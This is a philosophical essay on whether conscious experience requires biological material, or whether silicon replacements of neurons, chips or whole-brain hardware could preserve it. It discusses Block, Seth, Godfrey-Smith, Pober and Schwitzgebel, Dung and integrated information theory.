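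The identity theory makes the stronger claim that seeing red is a certain neural state, not a separate thing that neurons produce. If so, a system can't have that experience merely by containing something that performs the same function.

A conscious state can't consist only of neural chemistry. *Does neural computation feel like something?* points out that only some levels of the brain's processing are conscious, and that it is unclear why. Neurons whose activity produces no experience also send signals by moving ions across their membranes. An identity theorist therefore has to say that seeing red is a pattern of activity *in* neurons, and then explain why the same pattern in other materials would be a different state.

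A common complaint is that nobody can explain why a particular chemical process should feel like anything. Identity theorists reply that identities need evidence but no further explanation. For example, a reader may ask how anyone knows that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, but once she accepts that he was, she can't sensibly ask why Twain always turned up wherever Clemens did.

If experience and the chemistry are the same thing, no mechanism is needed by which one gives rise to the other. But the identity theorist still needs evidence like the evidence that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Chemists accepted that identity because the behaviour of those molecules explains why water freezes, boils and dissolves salt, and no other account does this as well. A neural state can explain why a woman calls a tomato red. But if a chip in its place would have led her to say the same thing, her words fit the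 view that experience is the role the state plays at least as well as the view that it is the chemistry. Saad's point about correlations implies that examining more living brains won't easily decide between these views.

There is also a positive argument for the identity theory. Pain makes people wince. If some neural process also fully explains the wincing, the simplest view is that the pain is that process, since otherwise the wincing would have two complete causes.

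This is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't exclude silicon. An electronic process causes Robot's wincing, so someone who already thought Robot was in pain could identify his pain with that process. David Lewis took roughly this view of his imaginary Martians, who feel pain when fluid inflates small cavities in their feet. Pain might be like jade, which turned out to be two different minerals that share a name.

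To exclude Robot, the identity theorist has to add that only one type of physical state can be an experience of pain. Even then, it would follow only that Robot does not experience pain. His state could still be some other experience that Dave has never had.

### Block's proposal

Block distinguishes the computations a brain performs from the processes that carry them out. He calls these processes subcomputational and thinks experience may depend on them. In a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he says that on this view the mechanism matters, not the material. Neurons use potassium, calcium and chloride ions, but perhaps neurons made with other ions would do just as well, and he doesn't rule out "some silicon way of doing it". Carroll compares this to an abacus, which adds by a different process from an electronic calculator. The process might matter, but it wouldn't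 matter whether the abacus was wood or iron.

Block also distinguishes processes that a computer can carry out by running the corresponding computation from those it can only simulate. Reasoning is probably the first kind, since a machine that goes through the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning. Freezing is the second kind, since a computer model of freezing doesn't freeze anything, just as a model of a hurricane doesn't get anyone wet. He thinks nobody knows whether consciousness is more like reasoning or more like freezing.

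Block's main candidate for the mechanism is electrochemical signalling. In most of the brain, a chemical signal reaches a neuron, which converts it into an electrical signal and then releases chemicals at its far end. He finds it remarkable that nervous systems use such a roundabout process, and looks for clues to the reason in the early history of animals.

In 2023, evidence from chromosomes suggested that comb jellies, a group of transparent sea animals, were the first animals to branch off from the rest. Most biologists had long thought that sponges, which have no nervous system, branched off first. Comb jellies do have a nervous system, and Block's paper cites research by Burkhardt and colleagues (2023) that found it to be entirely electrical during at least one stage of their lives, except for chemical synapses where it connects to the senses and muscles. Block told Carroll that this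 electrical design was an evolutionary dead end, whereas electrochemical nervous systems led to much more complex animals, including us. He suggests that the chemical step may be what made consciousness possible.

The comparison is weak evidence for that. Block acknowledges that the history is unsettled and that newer findings may count against the 2023 result, though he guesses that comb jellies would be a dead end either way. A listener who commented on the interview objected to calling them a dead end, because comb jellies have survived for a very long time and evolution doesn't aim at complexity. The comparison also covers only one group of animals, which differs from insects and mammals in many other ways, and nobody knows whether comb jellies lack experience.

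A more basic problem is that the functions of chemical synapses may explain why they helped animals become complex. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a 2025 blog post about Block's paper, describes two functions that Block considers. One is inhibition, in which one neuron makes another less likely to fire, but Block accepts that some electrical synapses can do this too. The other is learning, which in living brains requires chemical synapses. If animals with electrical nervous systems stayed simple because they couldn't learn much, that shows the value of learning, but not that chemical signals contribute anything to experience beyond what they enable the animal to do.

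So we can learn very little from comb jellies about replacing a chemical synapse with an electronic link (4). Their electrical connections presumably didn't do everything that chemical synapses do in a mammal, but we are assuming that the electronic link does. It inhibits whenever the original synapse would have, and strengthens or weakens with use in the same way. To test Block's proposal, biologists would need two animals with the same abilities, one electrical and one electrochemical, and a way to find out whether only the second had experience.

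Block thinks we can judge other beings only by extrapolating from ourselves, either from what our brains compute or from the mechanisms that do the computing. He sees no reason to favour one over the other, and gives each a probability of 50 per cent. He doesn't claim to have shown that chemistry matters, and his reasoning supports suspending judgement about silicon rather than concluding that Dave's experience would fade.

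### Which molecules matter?

Pylyshyn asked Searle which kind of stuff was supposed to matter, and the same question applies to every proposal to draw the line at biochemistry. The table compares four possible answers and shows whether the replaced part keeps the property that experience is supposed to need.

| What experience needs | 2. A fresh copy of a protein | 3. A synthetic channel | 4. An electronic link | 5. A single chip |
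|---|---|---|---|---|
| The particular proteins that neurons use | Keeps it | Loses it | Loses it | Loses it |
| Sodium and potassium ions crossing a membrane | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Loses it |
| A chemical signal between cells | Keeps it | Keeps it | Loses it | Keeps it |
| Any controlled flow of electric charge | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

Someone who says that experience needs "electrochemical signalling" could mean either of the two middle answers, which have opposite implications for both electronic replacements. If the ions matter, the electronic link is harmless, because both neurons still move ions. If the chemical signal matters, the link is a threat but the first chip isn't, because it still takes in and releases the right substances. Chips would become a threat only when the surgeon connects a second one to the first by an ordinary digital link.

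The answer in the top row is the easiest to apply, but there is little reason to accept it. People inherit slightly different versions of many proteins. If a woman had an unusual receptor that did everything the common version does, it would be strange if she had no experience, or a different experience, because of it.

Colour vision offers a real case in which a different molecule might change experience. The two kinds of cone most important for telling red from green normally contain different pigments. In one inherited form of colour blindness, both kinds contain the first pigment, and in another, both contain the second. Block explains to Carroll that someone who inherited both conditions would have the pigments swapped, and could tell red from green about as well as anyone else. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin pointed out that these people may see red where others see green. Block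 says that such people certainly exist, but whether their colours are reversed depends on assumptions about the wiring behind the cones that nobody can currently test.

Even if their colours are reversed, that wouldn't show that the pigment's chemistry matters in itself. Swapping the pigments changes which cones respond most strongly to a tomato, and therefore which neurons fire. A synthetic pigment that responded to light exactly as the original did would make the same neurons fire, and nothing in the example suggests that it would change what anyone sees.

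A reader commenting on the blog post argues that neurotransmitters might be central to consciousness, because psychedelic drugs with a similar structure can transform perception. The author replies that these drugs also change how likely neurons are to fire.

### Does the mechanism turn out to be another function?

Block allows other ions, so he can accept a different chemistry with the same physiology. This makes his view more plausible than a rule about particular molecules, but it also makes it harder to say which substitutes he should reject. If other ions can be substituted, perhaps other charged particles can too. A transistor controls a flow of charge, so a loose enough description of what ion channels do would also apply to the transistors in an ordinary chip. Block needs a description that allows other ions but excludes transistors, and a reason for choosing it.

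*Does consciousness require biology?* concludes that the dispute between function and biology is really about which level of function matters, because whatever carries out one role also plays a role at a lower level. Some people who emphasise biology would accept this. In IAI's *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, Godfrey-Smith denies that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in consciousness just because of what they are made of.

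Redescribing the mechanism as a more detailed functional role doesn't show that a silicon replacement would preserve consciousness, since a chip that reproduces only a neuron's firing would not play that role. But a program that tracked every ion (8) might. To exclude such a program, Block would have to say that the ions must really move, just as water must really freeze. Functionalists could not accommodate this view by describing the role in still more detail. But Block's evidence about synapses concerns what they enable an animal to do, so it doesn't support this stronger view.

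The blog post sums up the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's response to Block as "Where's the mechanism?" No known process leads from a particular chemistry to experience. Block agrees that a breakthrough would be necessary if biology is crucial, and worries that people won't look for one unless they recognise this. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) notes that physical differences between a computer and a living body don't by themselves show that biology is necessary.

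Block's opponents have no mechanism that leads from functional organisation to experience either. If the lack of a mechanism is a reason to reject biochemistry, it is equally a reason to reject function. The functionalist's advantage, if there is one, is the fading argument. Someone who draws the line at chemistry still has to accept that Joe is mistaken about his own experience, and nothing about sodium or neurotransmitters makes that easier to believe.

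### Would the line exclude other minds?

Drawing the line at our own biochemistry could also affect which animals count as conscious. Molluscs and vertebrates share only some of the small proteins that neurons use as signals, and many mollusc neurons lack a clear division between branches that receive signals and branches that send them. A strict enough rule about neural chemistry could therefore exclude octopuses, which are molluscs.

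Pober and Schwitzgebel extend this worry to the whole observable universe. They grant that humanlike experience might need something very like a human brain, but ask whether experience *of any kind* needs our chemistry. Their argument has three premises.

The premise is that the universe contains, over its whole history, at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species, meaning species capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, whether or not they are conscious. In one survey, scientists' median estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, so a thousand species would be one for every billion galaxies. Some astrobiologists think Earth's civilisation might be the only one, but the premise could still be true even if the usual estimates are much too high.

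*These species have substantially different substrates.* Life on Earth builds its proteins from a standard set of twenty amino acids. About 10<sup>54</sup> sets are possible using the same elements, and a partial search found thousands that match ours on some of its useful properties. Other environments may favour other elements. In sulphuric acid, found in the clouds of Venus, silicon forms many more stable compounds than it does in water, while most other elements form fewer. Life there might still use carbon chains, but with silicon attached. Life based on chains of silicon itself is much less promising, and one group of researchers considers it "almost certainly impossible".

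A sophisticated animal needs billions of cells, or something equivalent, and a control system whose signals can change with experience. Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason why only our chemistry could provide these. Bacteria, fungi and plants send signals without neurons.

*Some of the species with different substrates are conscious.* Pober and Schwitzgebel base this claim on what they call the Copernican Principle of Consciousness. Astronomers assume, unless they learn otherwise, that Earth isn't at a special place in the universe. Pober and Schwitzgebel think we should likewise assume that we aren't special among behaviourally sophisticated beings in having experience. If only 2 per cent of such species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them. We would be less lucky if 20 per cent were, and then two hundred out of a thousand such species would be conscious. It would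 be surprising if all two hundred shared our chemistry.

They conclude that consciousness can exist in substantially different substrates.

The appeal to luck is less persuasive than it looks, because anyone who reflects on her own experience belongs to a conscious species, however rare consciousness is. Our being conscious is therefore hardly evidence that most sophisticated species are, just as our living on a habitable planet is hardly evidence that most planets are habitable. But the argument can survive without the appeal to luck. If we have no reason to think that our particular amino acids matter to experience, it is arbitrary to assume that they do, whether or not luck is involved.

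The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because Pober and Schwitzgebel count a substrate as "substantially" different as long as its basic chemical building blocks differ from any found on Earth. A species with a few unfamiliar amino acids could meet this standard and still have cells that pump sodium and potassium and release chemicals at synapses. Pober and Schwitzgebel expect differences in chemistry to produce larger differences in cells and brains, which is plausible, but they acknowledge that this is a conjecture.

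For this reason, the argument counts heavily against the top row of the table and much less against the others. Someone who thinks that experience needs the particular proteins in human neurons has to deny that any species with different proteins is conscious. Block could accept all three premises, since aliens might have electrochemical signalling that uses other molecules. He would only have to deny that sophisticated species without any electrochemical signalling were conscious, and the argument doesn't establish that such species exist.

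It also leaves open whether computer chips could support conscious experience, which is why the authors can still disagree about that. Pober assumes by default that untested materials can't, but he doesn't require metabolism or any other particular living process, so he isn't claiming that experience needs biology. Schwitzgebel thinks the failure of neural replacement is at best very weak evidence against silicon in general, because a chip that works poorly as a neuron might still work well in a different kind of mind.

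Schwitzgebel's position seems to fit the principle he shares with Pober more naturally than Pober's does. They define behavioural sophistication without mentioning how a being came to exist, so a machine capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation would qualify. Pober could reply that the principle is only a default, which knowledge of how a machine was built might override. For example, if engineers had trained the machine to imitate human conversation, its conversation would be weaker evidence of experience than an alien's. But this doubt would come from how the engineers trained the machine, so it would apply equally to one made of proteins and trained the same way.

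## Can the line be drawn at being alive?

Someone who thinks biology matters to experience can say that the important thing is how living cells use proteins, ions and neurotransmitters together to keep themselves going, rather than any one of these ingredients. A cell uses energy from food to pump ions, repair damage and build the proteins that do this work. A chip runs on a battery, and somebody else has to fix it if part of it breaks.

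In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He calls this "biological naturalism", a name Searle had used for a different view, that conscious states are higher-level properties of the brain's biology. Seth's view doesn't mention neurons, and it allows for life that isn't based on carbon.

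### From prediction to self-production

Seth starts with perception. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain is always guessing what is causing the signals from the senses. It predicts the signals, compares its predictions with what arrives, and adjusts its guess to reduce the error. Seth thinks these guesses make up what we experience.

The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, mainly to control them. When someone stands up, their blood pressure has to rise briefly or they may faint. The brain can treat a predicted pressure as a target and change the actual pressure to match it. Such predictions serve to keep us alive rather than to find out what is there, as visual predictions do. Seth thinks this difference helps explain why emotions feel good or bad, while vision presents objects in space.

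Single cells also do this upkeep. Some neurons may fire partly to prevent a build-up of chemicals that would damage them, so a spike could be both a signal and part of the cell's maintenance. Cells also continually rebuild their own components and outer boundary, which biologists call *autopoiesis*, or self-production. A car factory doesn't do this, because it makes cars rather than the parts of the factory.

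The last step uses the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things resist falling apart. Suppose a system receives a signal *s*, and its model of the world gives that signal a probability *p*(*s*). The less probable the signal, the larger its *surprisal*, −ln *p*(*s*). A living thing has to keep its average surprisal low, because it can survive in only a few of the states it could be in. It can't measure surprisal directly, but it can reduce a quantity that is never smaller, called variational free energy:

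*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*

*D*, which is never negative, measures how far the system's current guess about the cause of the signal is from the best guess its model allows. Perception improves the guess, which reduces *D*. Action, such as shivering in the cold, leads to less surprising signals. Under some simplifying assumptions, reducing *F* amounts to reducing prediction error. Seth concludes that perceiving and staying alive are closely related, and perhaps the same process.

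This step is the least secure because variational free energy is defined by probabilities, whereas the free energy a cell uses in metabolism is a physical quantity measured in joules. Seth suggests that minimising one is in some sense physically the same as minimising the other, but he acknowledges that people still disagree about what this means. The formula also isn't specific to living things, and a program can minimise *F* too. Seth replies that in a living thing the process is continuous and tied to its material, and that a program only abstracts from it.

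Seth also distinguishes two conclusions. The first is that we can understand human experience only by taking into account that we are living things, and the second is that experience depends on living material. Seth thinks the first is easier to defend, but little about chips follows from it. We need to know about typewriters to understand why the letters on a laptop keyboard are in that order, but the laptop doesn't need a typewriter inside it. Seth is drawn to the second conclusion, though he says his case for it isn't watertight.

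### Can we separate what a brain does from what it is?

Seth goes further mainly because he doubts anyone can separate a brain's functions from its material. He argues that neurons do many things a chip would struggle to copy. He also argues that a program gives the same result on different computers because the machines use energy to correct errors, so that every 1 stays a 1. Brains use very little energy, so they probably don't have enough to do this. If they compute at all, they may perform what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls *mortal computation*, which can't outlive the hardware that carries it out.

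Seth adds that programmers can predict what a program will do without knowing about the electrons in the machine, because the machine's designers made sure that such details don't matter. Nobody designed brains this way. Researchers now have measures of how well large-scale facts alone predict a system's large-scale behaviour, so they may be able to find out how closely brains resemble computers in this respect.

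One of Seth's examples seems to me to count against drawing the line at life, however.

Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure programmable silicon chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components lay relative to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. Their function was tied to their material, but nobody thinks they were alive. The brain's function may well be tied to its material too, which would make the brain hard to copy. That difficulty wouldn't show that a successful copy felt nothing, and Seth says his arguments don't rule out conscious silicon.

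### Metabolism and energy

In his 2016 paper, Godfrey-Smith starts from the cell, where metabolism takes place in water at a scale of nanometres. Water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. He thinks our intuition that mere matter couldn't produce experience comes from picturing large machines whose parts push one another, and that we should trust that intuition less once we know what happens in cells.

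Even simple cells respond to their surroundings in ways that keep them alive. The bacterium *E. coli* compares the chemicals around it with those of a few seconds earlier. If conditions are improving, it keeps swimming straight, and if they are getting worse, it tumbles and heads in a random direction. Godfrey-Smith thinks this gives it a point of view in a minimal sense. A digital camera also senses and computes, but it has no metabolism to maintain.

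Godfrey-Smith doesn't conclude that bacteria feel anything, because he thinks experience also needs richer forms of sensing and action. He also leaves open whether metabolism and these simple responses could, in principle, exist without each other. Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, replies that Godfrey-Smith fails to make sense of any of the steps from matter to life, from life to simple cognition, and from cognition to experience. Even if the steps work, they describe how experience arose in animals, and there may be other ways to produce it, just as bats fly without the feathers that help to explain how birds came to fly.

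Paul Thagard argues in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022) that information processing depends on the material of the system doing it, because real information processing uses energy, and how a system gets and uses energy depends on its material. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Thagard cites an estimate that an artificial network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, which is 25 million times as much.

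That is a serious problem for fitting the network inside a skull, but it doesn't show that the network would feel nothing. Petrol and electric cars use energy very differently, yet both can carry passengers. Thagard acknowledges that his argument isn't strictly deductive. Poczobut, in *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?*, quotes him as allowing that some future simulations might be conscious, though Thagard finds it equally plausible that they won't be.

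In 2025, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defended a related view they call biological computationalism. They accept that brains compute, but think brains do it differently from digital computers. Spikes are separate events within continuous electrical and chemical processes, activity at each scale affects activity at the others, and a limited energy supply shapes all of it. They suggest that experience may need this kind of computation. Living cells still wouldn't be necessary in principle, since engineers might find another material that computes in the same way.

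### Which views exclude artificial consciousness?

Saad's biological requirement is that nothing can have an experience without having a biological state. Seth's claim about living material implies this requirement if we count every living system as biological, though even then someone could create artificial consciousness by creating artificial life. The requirement doesn't follow from Seth's claim about how to understand human experience, from Thagard's argument, or from Godfrey-Smith's claim that we have no reason to expect a computer to have experience like ours. Nor does it follow from the view that all living things are conscious, because that view leaves open whether anything else is.

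Scientific theories of consciousness can also come in versions that differ on this point. According to global workspace theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the brain makes the state's content available to many systems at once. Saad notes that one version describes the workspace in terms of neurons, which would exclude a computer, while another describes only what the workspace does. Here too, experiments on people can't easily separate the workspace's role from the neurons that carry it out.

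### Why the line looks principled

Being alive meets the conditions for a principled line better than a list of molecules does. We can describe metabolism and self-production without mentioning consciousness. The rule would also exclude any chip that didn't maintain itself, whatever it was made of, so it wasn't designed to exclude silicon.

The rule fits ordinary protein turnover especially well. A rule about particular atoms has to make an exception for turnover, but on this view renewal is part of what matters. A neuron replaces its proteins because it is alive, and it would eventually die if it stopped. A new protein therefore differs clearly from a chip, because the cell made the protein.

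The rule could plausibly require the system to organise its own renewal. A synthetic channel (replacement 3) might then be harmless if the cell could install and replace it, but not if a surgeon had to. The rule can't require every molecule to be renewed, because some of the proteins in rats' nuclear pores last more than a year. It also can't require cells to make everything themselves, because the lysine in the mouse experiment came from food.

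Independent evidence that life matters to experience is harder to find. A patient under general anaesthetic usually has no experience, though her cells are alive. The biochemist Nick Lane, whose work Seth discusses, thinks anaesthetics disrupt processes in mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy from food. He thinks these processes generate electromagnetic fields that play a key role in consciousness. If he is right, one aspect of metabolism varies with experience, but anaesthetics also change the firing of neurons, so that varies with experience too.

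Seth points out that every known conscious system is alive. This is some evidence for his view, biological naturalism, but every known conscious system also has a complex functional organisation. He concludes only that biological naturalism is no more speculative than the view that computation is enough for consciousness.

### A living woman with an artificial visual cortex

Suppose surgeons replace a woman's visual cortex with chips that send the rest of her brain the signals it would have received, as in replacement 6. Her body and most of her neurons are still alive. She looks at a tomato and says that it is red. Under the rule, whether she can have any visual experience depends on what has to be alive.

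If only the organism as a whole has to be alive, she meets the condition. This fits Seth's idea that experience helps to regulate the body. But the surgeons could then replace her whole brain, and she would still meet the condition as long as the hardware kept her body working. If her body later died while a machine kept sending the hardware the same signals the body had sent, her experience would have to end, even though nothing had changed in the part that did her seeing and thinking.

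If most of the brain has to be alive, she still meets the condition, but she would stop meeting it if the surgeons replaced enough other regions. Her experience would then have to vanish at some point or fade along the way, as in the series from Dave to Robot. Presumably the living cells also have to help produce the experience. Suppose the surgeons left all her old neurons in place, with a good blood supply but no connection to the hardware that had taken over their work. Her brain would contain as much living tissue as before, but it is hard to believe that this idle tissue would keep her conscious.

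That suggests each part contributing to an experience has to be alive, which also fits Seth's point that every neuron maintains itself. On this view, the woman has lost her visual experience but can still hear and feel. Like Joe, she is wrong about her experience when she says she sees something red, though only her vision is affected.

Someone who takes this view also has to say which parts must be alive. A cochlear implant replaces the function of damaged cells in the inner ear by stimulating the auditory nerve, and people with these implants can hear. So on this view, the cells in the ear must help cause the experience of sound without being part of the system in which it arises. Someone can reasonably treat the visual cortex differently, but they need a theory of where in the brain experience arises.

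The table shows which replacements meet each version of the condition. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that experience survives, because life is supposed to be necessary for experience but not sufficient.

| Replacement | The organism must be alive | Most of the brain must be alive | Each contributing cell, or its replacement, must be alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. A synapse for an electronic link | Met | Met | Met |
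| 5. A neuron for a chip | Met | Met | Not met by the chip |
| 6. The visual cortex for chips | Met | Met | Not met for vision |
| 7. The whole brain for hardware, in a living body | Met | Not met | Not met |
| 8. The whole brain for a program, with no living body | Not met | Not met | Not met |

### What does life add?

Plants and bacteria are alive, but most people think they feel nothing. This is an objection to *biopsychism*, which *Could all life be sentient* describes as the position that all organisms feel, but not all matter does. Godfrey-Smith doesn't dismiss biopsychism, and asks what counts against it apart from its strangeness. But neither he nor Seth relies on it, and Seth says there can be life without consciousness.

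Those who think experience requires life, but deny that bacteria have it, must say what else it requires. Seth suggests that conscious creatures combine many signals from the body and the world to guide actions that help them survive. Godfrey-Smith proposes richer sensing and action. Both answers sound like descriptions of functional organisation. If bacteria lack experience because they lack that organisation, a machine that had it might be conscious.

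A defender of the biological view could reply that self-maintenance may be necessary for consciousness even if it isn't enough on its own, just as fire needs oxygen but oxygen alone doesn't start one. This is fair, but we know that fire needs oxygen because fires go out when we remove it. The equivalent test would be to remove self-maintenance from part of a brain while keeping its activity the same. The surgeons do this to the woman's visual cortex, and she reports no change.

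A machine might also be able to maintain itself. Suppose the chips in her visual cortex collected silicon from her blood and rebuilt their own circuits. Seth could accept that these chips were alive in the relevant sense. His view allows the properties of life to be functional at a finer level, as long as they are still the properties that make something alive. He would not accept that a program simulating this process was alive, since he thinks metabolism, like digestion, has to involve real materials.

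Ordinary chips could send exactly the same signals as the self-building chips but rely on a technician for repairs. If only the self-building chips preserve her sight, her experience depends on who does the repairs. This is hard to believe, partly because self-production is slow compared with experience. Most brain proteins last for days, while a glimpse of a tomato lasts less than a second, and a neuron that stopped making proteins would go on firing for a while. Cells pump ions from moment to moment, so pumping is a better candidate for what matters. But someone who chooses pumping is no longer drawing the line at self-production as a whole, and has to explain why this particular process matters.

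### Dung's argument from future science

Leonard Dung, in *Consciousness without biology*, argues that we can already predict the conclusions of an ideal science of consciousness. He imagines *psychological duplicates*, silicon machines that behave as people do in every situation and share our functional organisation at a coarse grain. These machines needn't copy individual neurons, so the difficulty of building an exact artificial neuron is less of a problem for his argument. He accepts that if psychological duplicates are still impossible, his conclusion is only conditional.

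Dung thinks scientists should begin with rough measures of consciousness, such as people's reports of what they see. They should check these measures against one another, correct or discard the ones that don't fit, and look for whatever explains why the rest go together. If they studied duplicates as well as people, they would find the same abilities to report, learn, reason and pay attention in both. A single explanation of these abilities would be simpler than a separate one for each group. A defender of the biological view would have to give separate explanations, or accept a shared mechanism and deny that it was consciousness. Dung thinks the second option abandons the method, because the method identifies consciousness with whatever explains the abilities.

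I don't think the denial is as costly as Dung suggests.

Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move quickly through water, but only sharks are fish. Similarly, one mechanism could explain the abilities of both people and duplicates even if only people had experience. Simplicity favours Dung's view only if the duplicates' abilities are among the things that a theory of consciousness has to explain, and his opponents can dispute that.

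Dung also argues that anyone who met the duplicates would find their consciousness as obvious as that of other people. As with Chalmers's society of partly silicon people, this is a prediction about what people would believe, and it doesn't establish whether they would be right.

His argument about scientific method is more persuasive when applied to the woman with the artificial visual cortex. Before the operation, scientists would treat her reports as good evidence of what she saw. Afterwards, anyone who thinks each contributing part must be alive has to reject the same reports about the same tomato, even though the same living neurons produce them. Scientists sometimes distrust a patient's reports, for instance when the brain areas she uses to judge her own mental states are damaged. But this woman's are undamaged, so the only reason to distrust her is the theory that visual experience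 needs living cells in the visual cortex.

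## Can the line be drawn at physical causal structure?

The chips in the woman's visual cortex send the rest of her brain the right signals, but inside the cortex they may act on one another quite differently from the neurons they replaced. On some theories of consciousness, whether she consciously sees the tomato depends on how these physical parts influence one another. These theories don't rule out silicon, but they require more than the right outputs.

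*From cacophony to hierarchy* contrasts this approach with computational functionalism, which holds that preserving the algorithm preserves consciousness. Two machines can run the same algorithm while their physical parts affect one another very differently. So someone who draws the line at physical causal structure will reject some machines that a computational functionalist would accept.

Some theories of consciousness can fit either approach, such as the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory. Lamme thinks the first wave of visual processing, which runs forward from the eyes, is unconscious, and that people consciously see things only when later areas of the brain send signals back to earlier ones. A program can pass results back to an earlier stage even if the hardware it runs on has no matching loop. Such a program could meet Lamme's requirement for experience if the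 feedback only has to be part of the algorithm, but not if it has to be a physical loop.

### How integrated information theory works

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues, is the most precise theory of this kind. Its supporters begin with features that they think every experience has, such as being unified, and work out what a physical system would need in order to have them. They conclude that its parts must influence one another as a whole, and they measure how far this is true with a number called φ (phi). In outline, the calculation goes like this:

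1. For each state the system could be in, find the probability of every possible next state.
2. Divide the system into parts and replace some of the signals between them with random noise. Measure how much less the system's present state now tells us about its own past and future.
3. Do this for every way of dividing the system. The division that makes the least difference determines φ.
4. Repeat the calculation for other sets of components. A set with a higher φ than any set that overlaps it is a *complex*, and only complexes are conscious.

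*Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) describes a further stage, in which researchers work out the causes and effects of each group of components in the complex and how these overlap. According to IIT, the resulting structure fully accounts for what the experience is like.

A simplified example shows why loops matter. Suppose two switches, A and B, each copy the other's last position. If A is on now, B will certainly be on next. If we cut the signal from A to B by replacing it with a coin toss, B has only a ½ chance of being on, so the cut loses −log<sub>2</sub> ½ = 1 bit of information. Cutting the signal from B to A loses the same amount. Because every cut loses information, the system is integrated.

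Now suppose that B still copies A, but A responds only to something outside the system. Cutting the connection from B to A changes nothing, because B had no effect on A. This is the least damaging cut, so φ is zero. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) applies this reasoning to every *feedforward* system, in which signals travel only one way. The first layer of such a system has no causes within it and the last layer has no effects within it, so the system can't form a complex, however complicated its behaviour.

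IIT does well on the conditions for a principled line. Its calculation doesn't mention consciousness, and ordinary turnover is harmless because a neuron with fresh proteins generally affects other neurons as it did before. Some independent evidence also supports IIT. In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Doerig, Schurger and colleagues report that a practical stand-in for φ is low in coma, intermediate in minimally conscious patients, and highest in awake people. But they offer a different explanation, that φ might be high in waking brains because those brains process information efficiently. A brain has to fit inside a skull, and networks with loops usually need fewer neurons than feedforward networks that do the same job.

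The theory also has some odd consequences. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that certain simple devices, including grids of logic gates, can have an arbitrarily high φ, and Tononi agreed. *Does neural computation feel like something?* points out that a brain could have a high φ even while all its neurons were silent, because φ is calculated from what the parts *could* do to one another.

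### Why hardware could pass where a simulation fails

If we treat each neuron's counterpart in replacement 7 as one component, the hardware has the same table of probabilities as the brain, and therefore the same φ. *When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023) describes IIT as allowing non-biological systems to be conscious if their networks have the right structure.

This isn't guaranteed, because IIT also compares finer and coarser divisions of a system into components. If the transistors inside a single counterpart formed a complex with a higher φ than the whole network, the network wouldn't be the conscious system. The engineers would at least have to make sure that the inside of each counterpart wasn't too integrated.

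In a conventional computer simulating the same brain (8), by contrast, the records of the neurons affect one another only through the processor, whose transistors are connected in the same way whatever program is running. IIT applies to those physical connections. Some of the circuits may form small complexes, but these needn't resemble the simulated brain. Hoel (2026) notes in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that IIT rules out consciousness even in a brain simulated on a computer.

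A supporter of IIT can reject Chalmers's claim about the clerk and his records, because IIT requires the neurons' counterparts to have causal powers of their own, and paper records have very few.

A supporter of IIT can agree that Dave's experience survives the gradual change into brain-like hardware, but she still faces the difficulty about Joe if the changes continue. Suppose engineers then merge the chips two at a time, so that one processor does the work of two and then of four, until the machine is a conventional computer. Its φ falls, but it talks about the basketball game as before. According to IIT, at some stage it will either suddenly lose its experience or have faded experience that it describes as vivid.

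### Oscillations and electromagnetic fields

Godfrey-Smith suggests that experience depends on the brain's large-scale rhythms of electrical activity, which doctors record as brain waves and which a wiring diagram leaves out. Many of these rhythms come from movements of ions too weak to make a neuron fire. He thinks these diffuse rhythms, combined with the targeted signals neurons send each other across synapses, are central to experience.

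Some of his evidence comes from fruit flies. Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan found that a shape moving across a fly's view produced brain oscillations at 20 to 30 cycles a second. This response grew or shrank with reward and was much weaker in a sleep-like state, while a slower wave was not. In a later experiment, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects flickering at different rates, of which flies normally attend to the larger. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more interesting, the flies' own fast oscillations synchronized with its flicker.

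Godfrey-Smith also points out that what someone sees at any moment combines with sounds, bodily feelings, mood and energy level to form a total way things feel. This is natural if experience involves large-scale activity that all these influences can disturb. He thinks Block's proposal about electrochemical signalling lacks a comparable link to what experience is like.

This is an advantage, but the link doesn't require the activity to be electrical. A program could also have a shared state that sights, sounds and moods all affect. The experiments on flies suggest that oscillations are related to attention, which is not the same as experience, and the firing of neurons changes along with the oscillations. Block also asks why electric lights, which flicker at many frequencies, don't have more obvious effects on experience if oscillations matter so much. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question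 and leaves it open.

Field theorists such as the biologist Johnjoe McFadden locate experience in the electromagnetic field that neurons generate together. This field is a single physical thing that extends across the brain, which might explain why experience is unified. Synchronised firing strengthens the field and often accompanies attention and awareness. Experiments on slices of rat cortex show that weak electric fields can change when neurons fire.

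If fields and oscillations affect firing, a chip surrounded by living neurons (5) has to help produce them to do everything the original neuron did for its neighbours. But once hardware has replaced the whole brain (7), each part could instead receive a digital message specifying how the field would have changed its timing. This would preserve the field's effects without the field. Someone who thinks experience needs the field would have to say that this hardware had no experience, even if it reported a headache.

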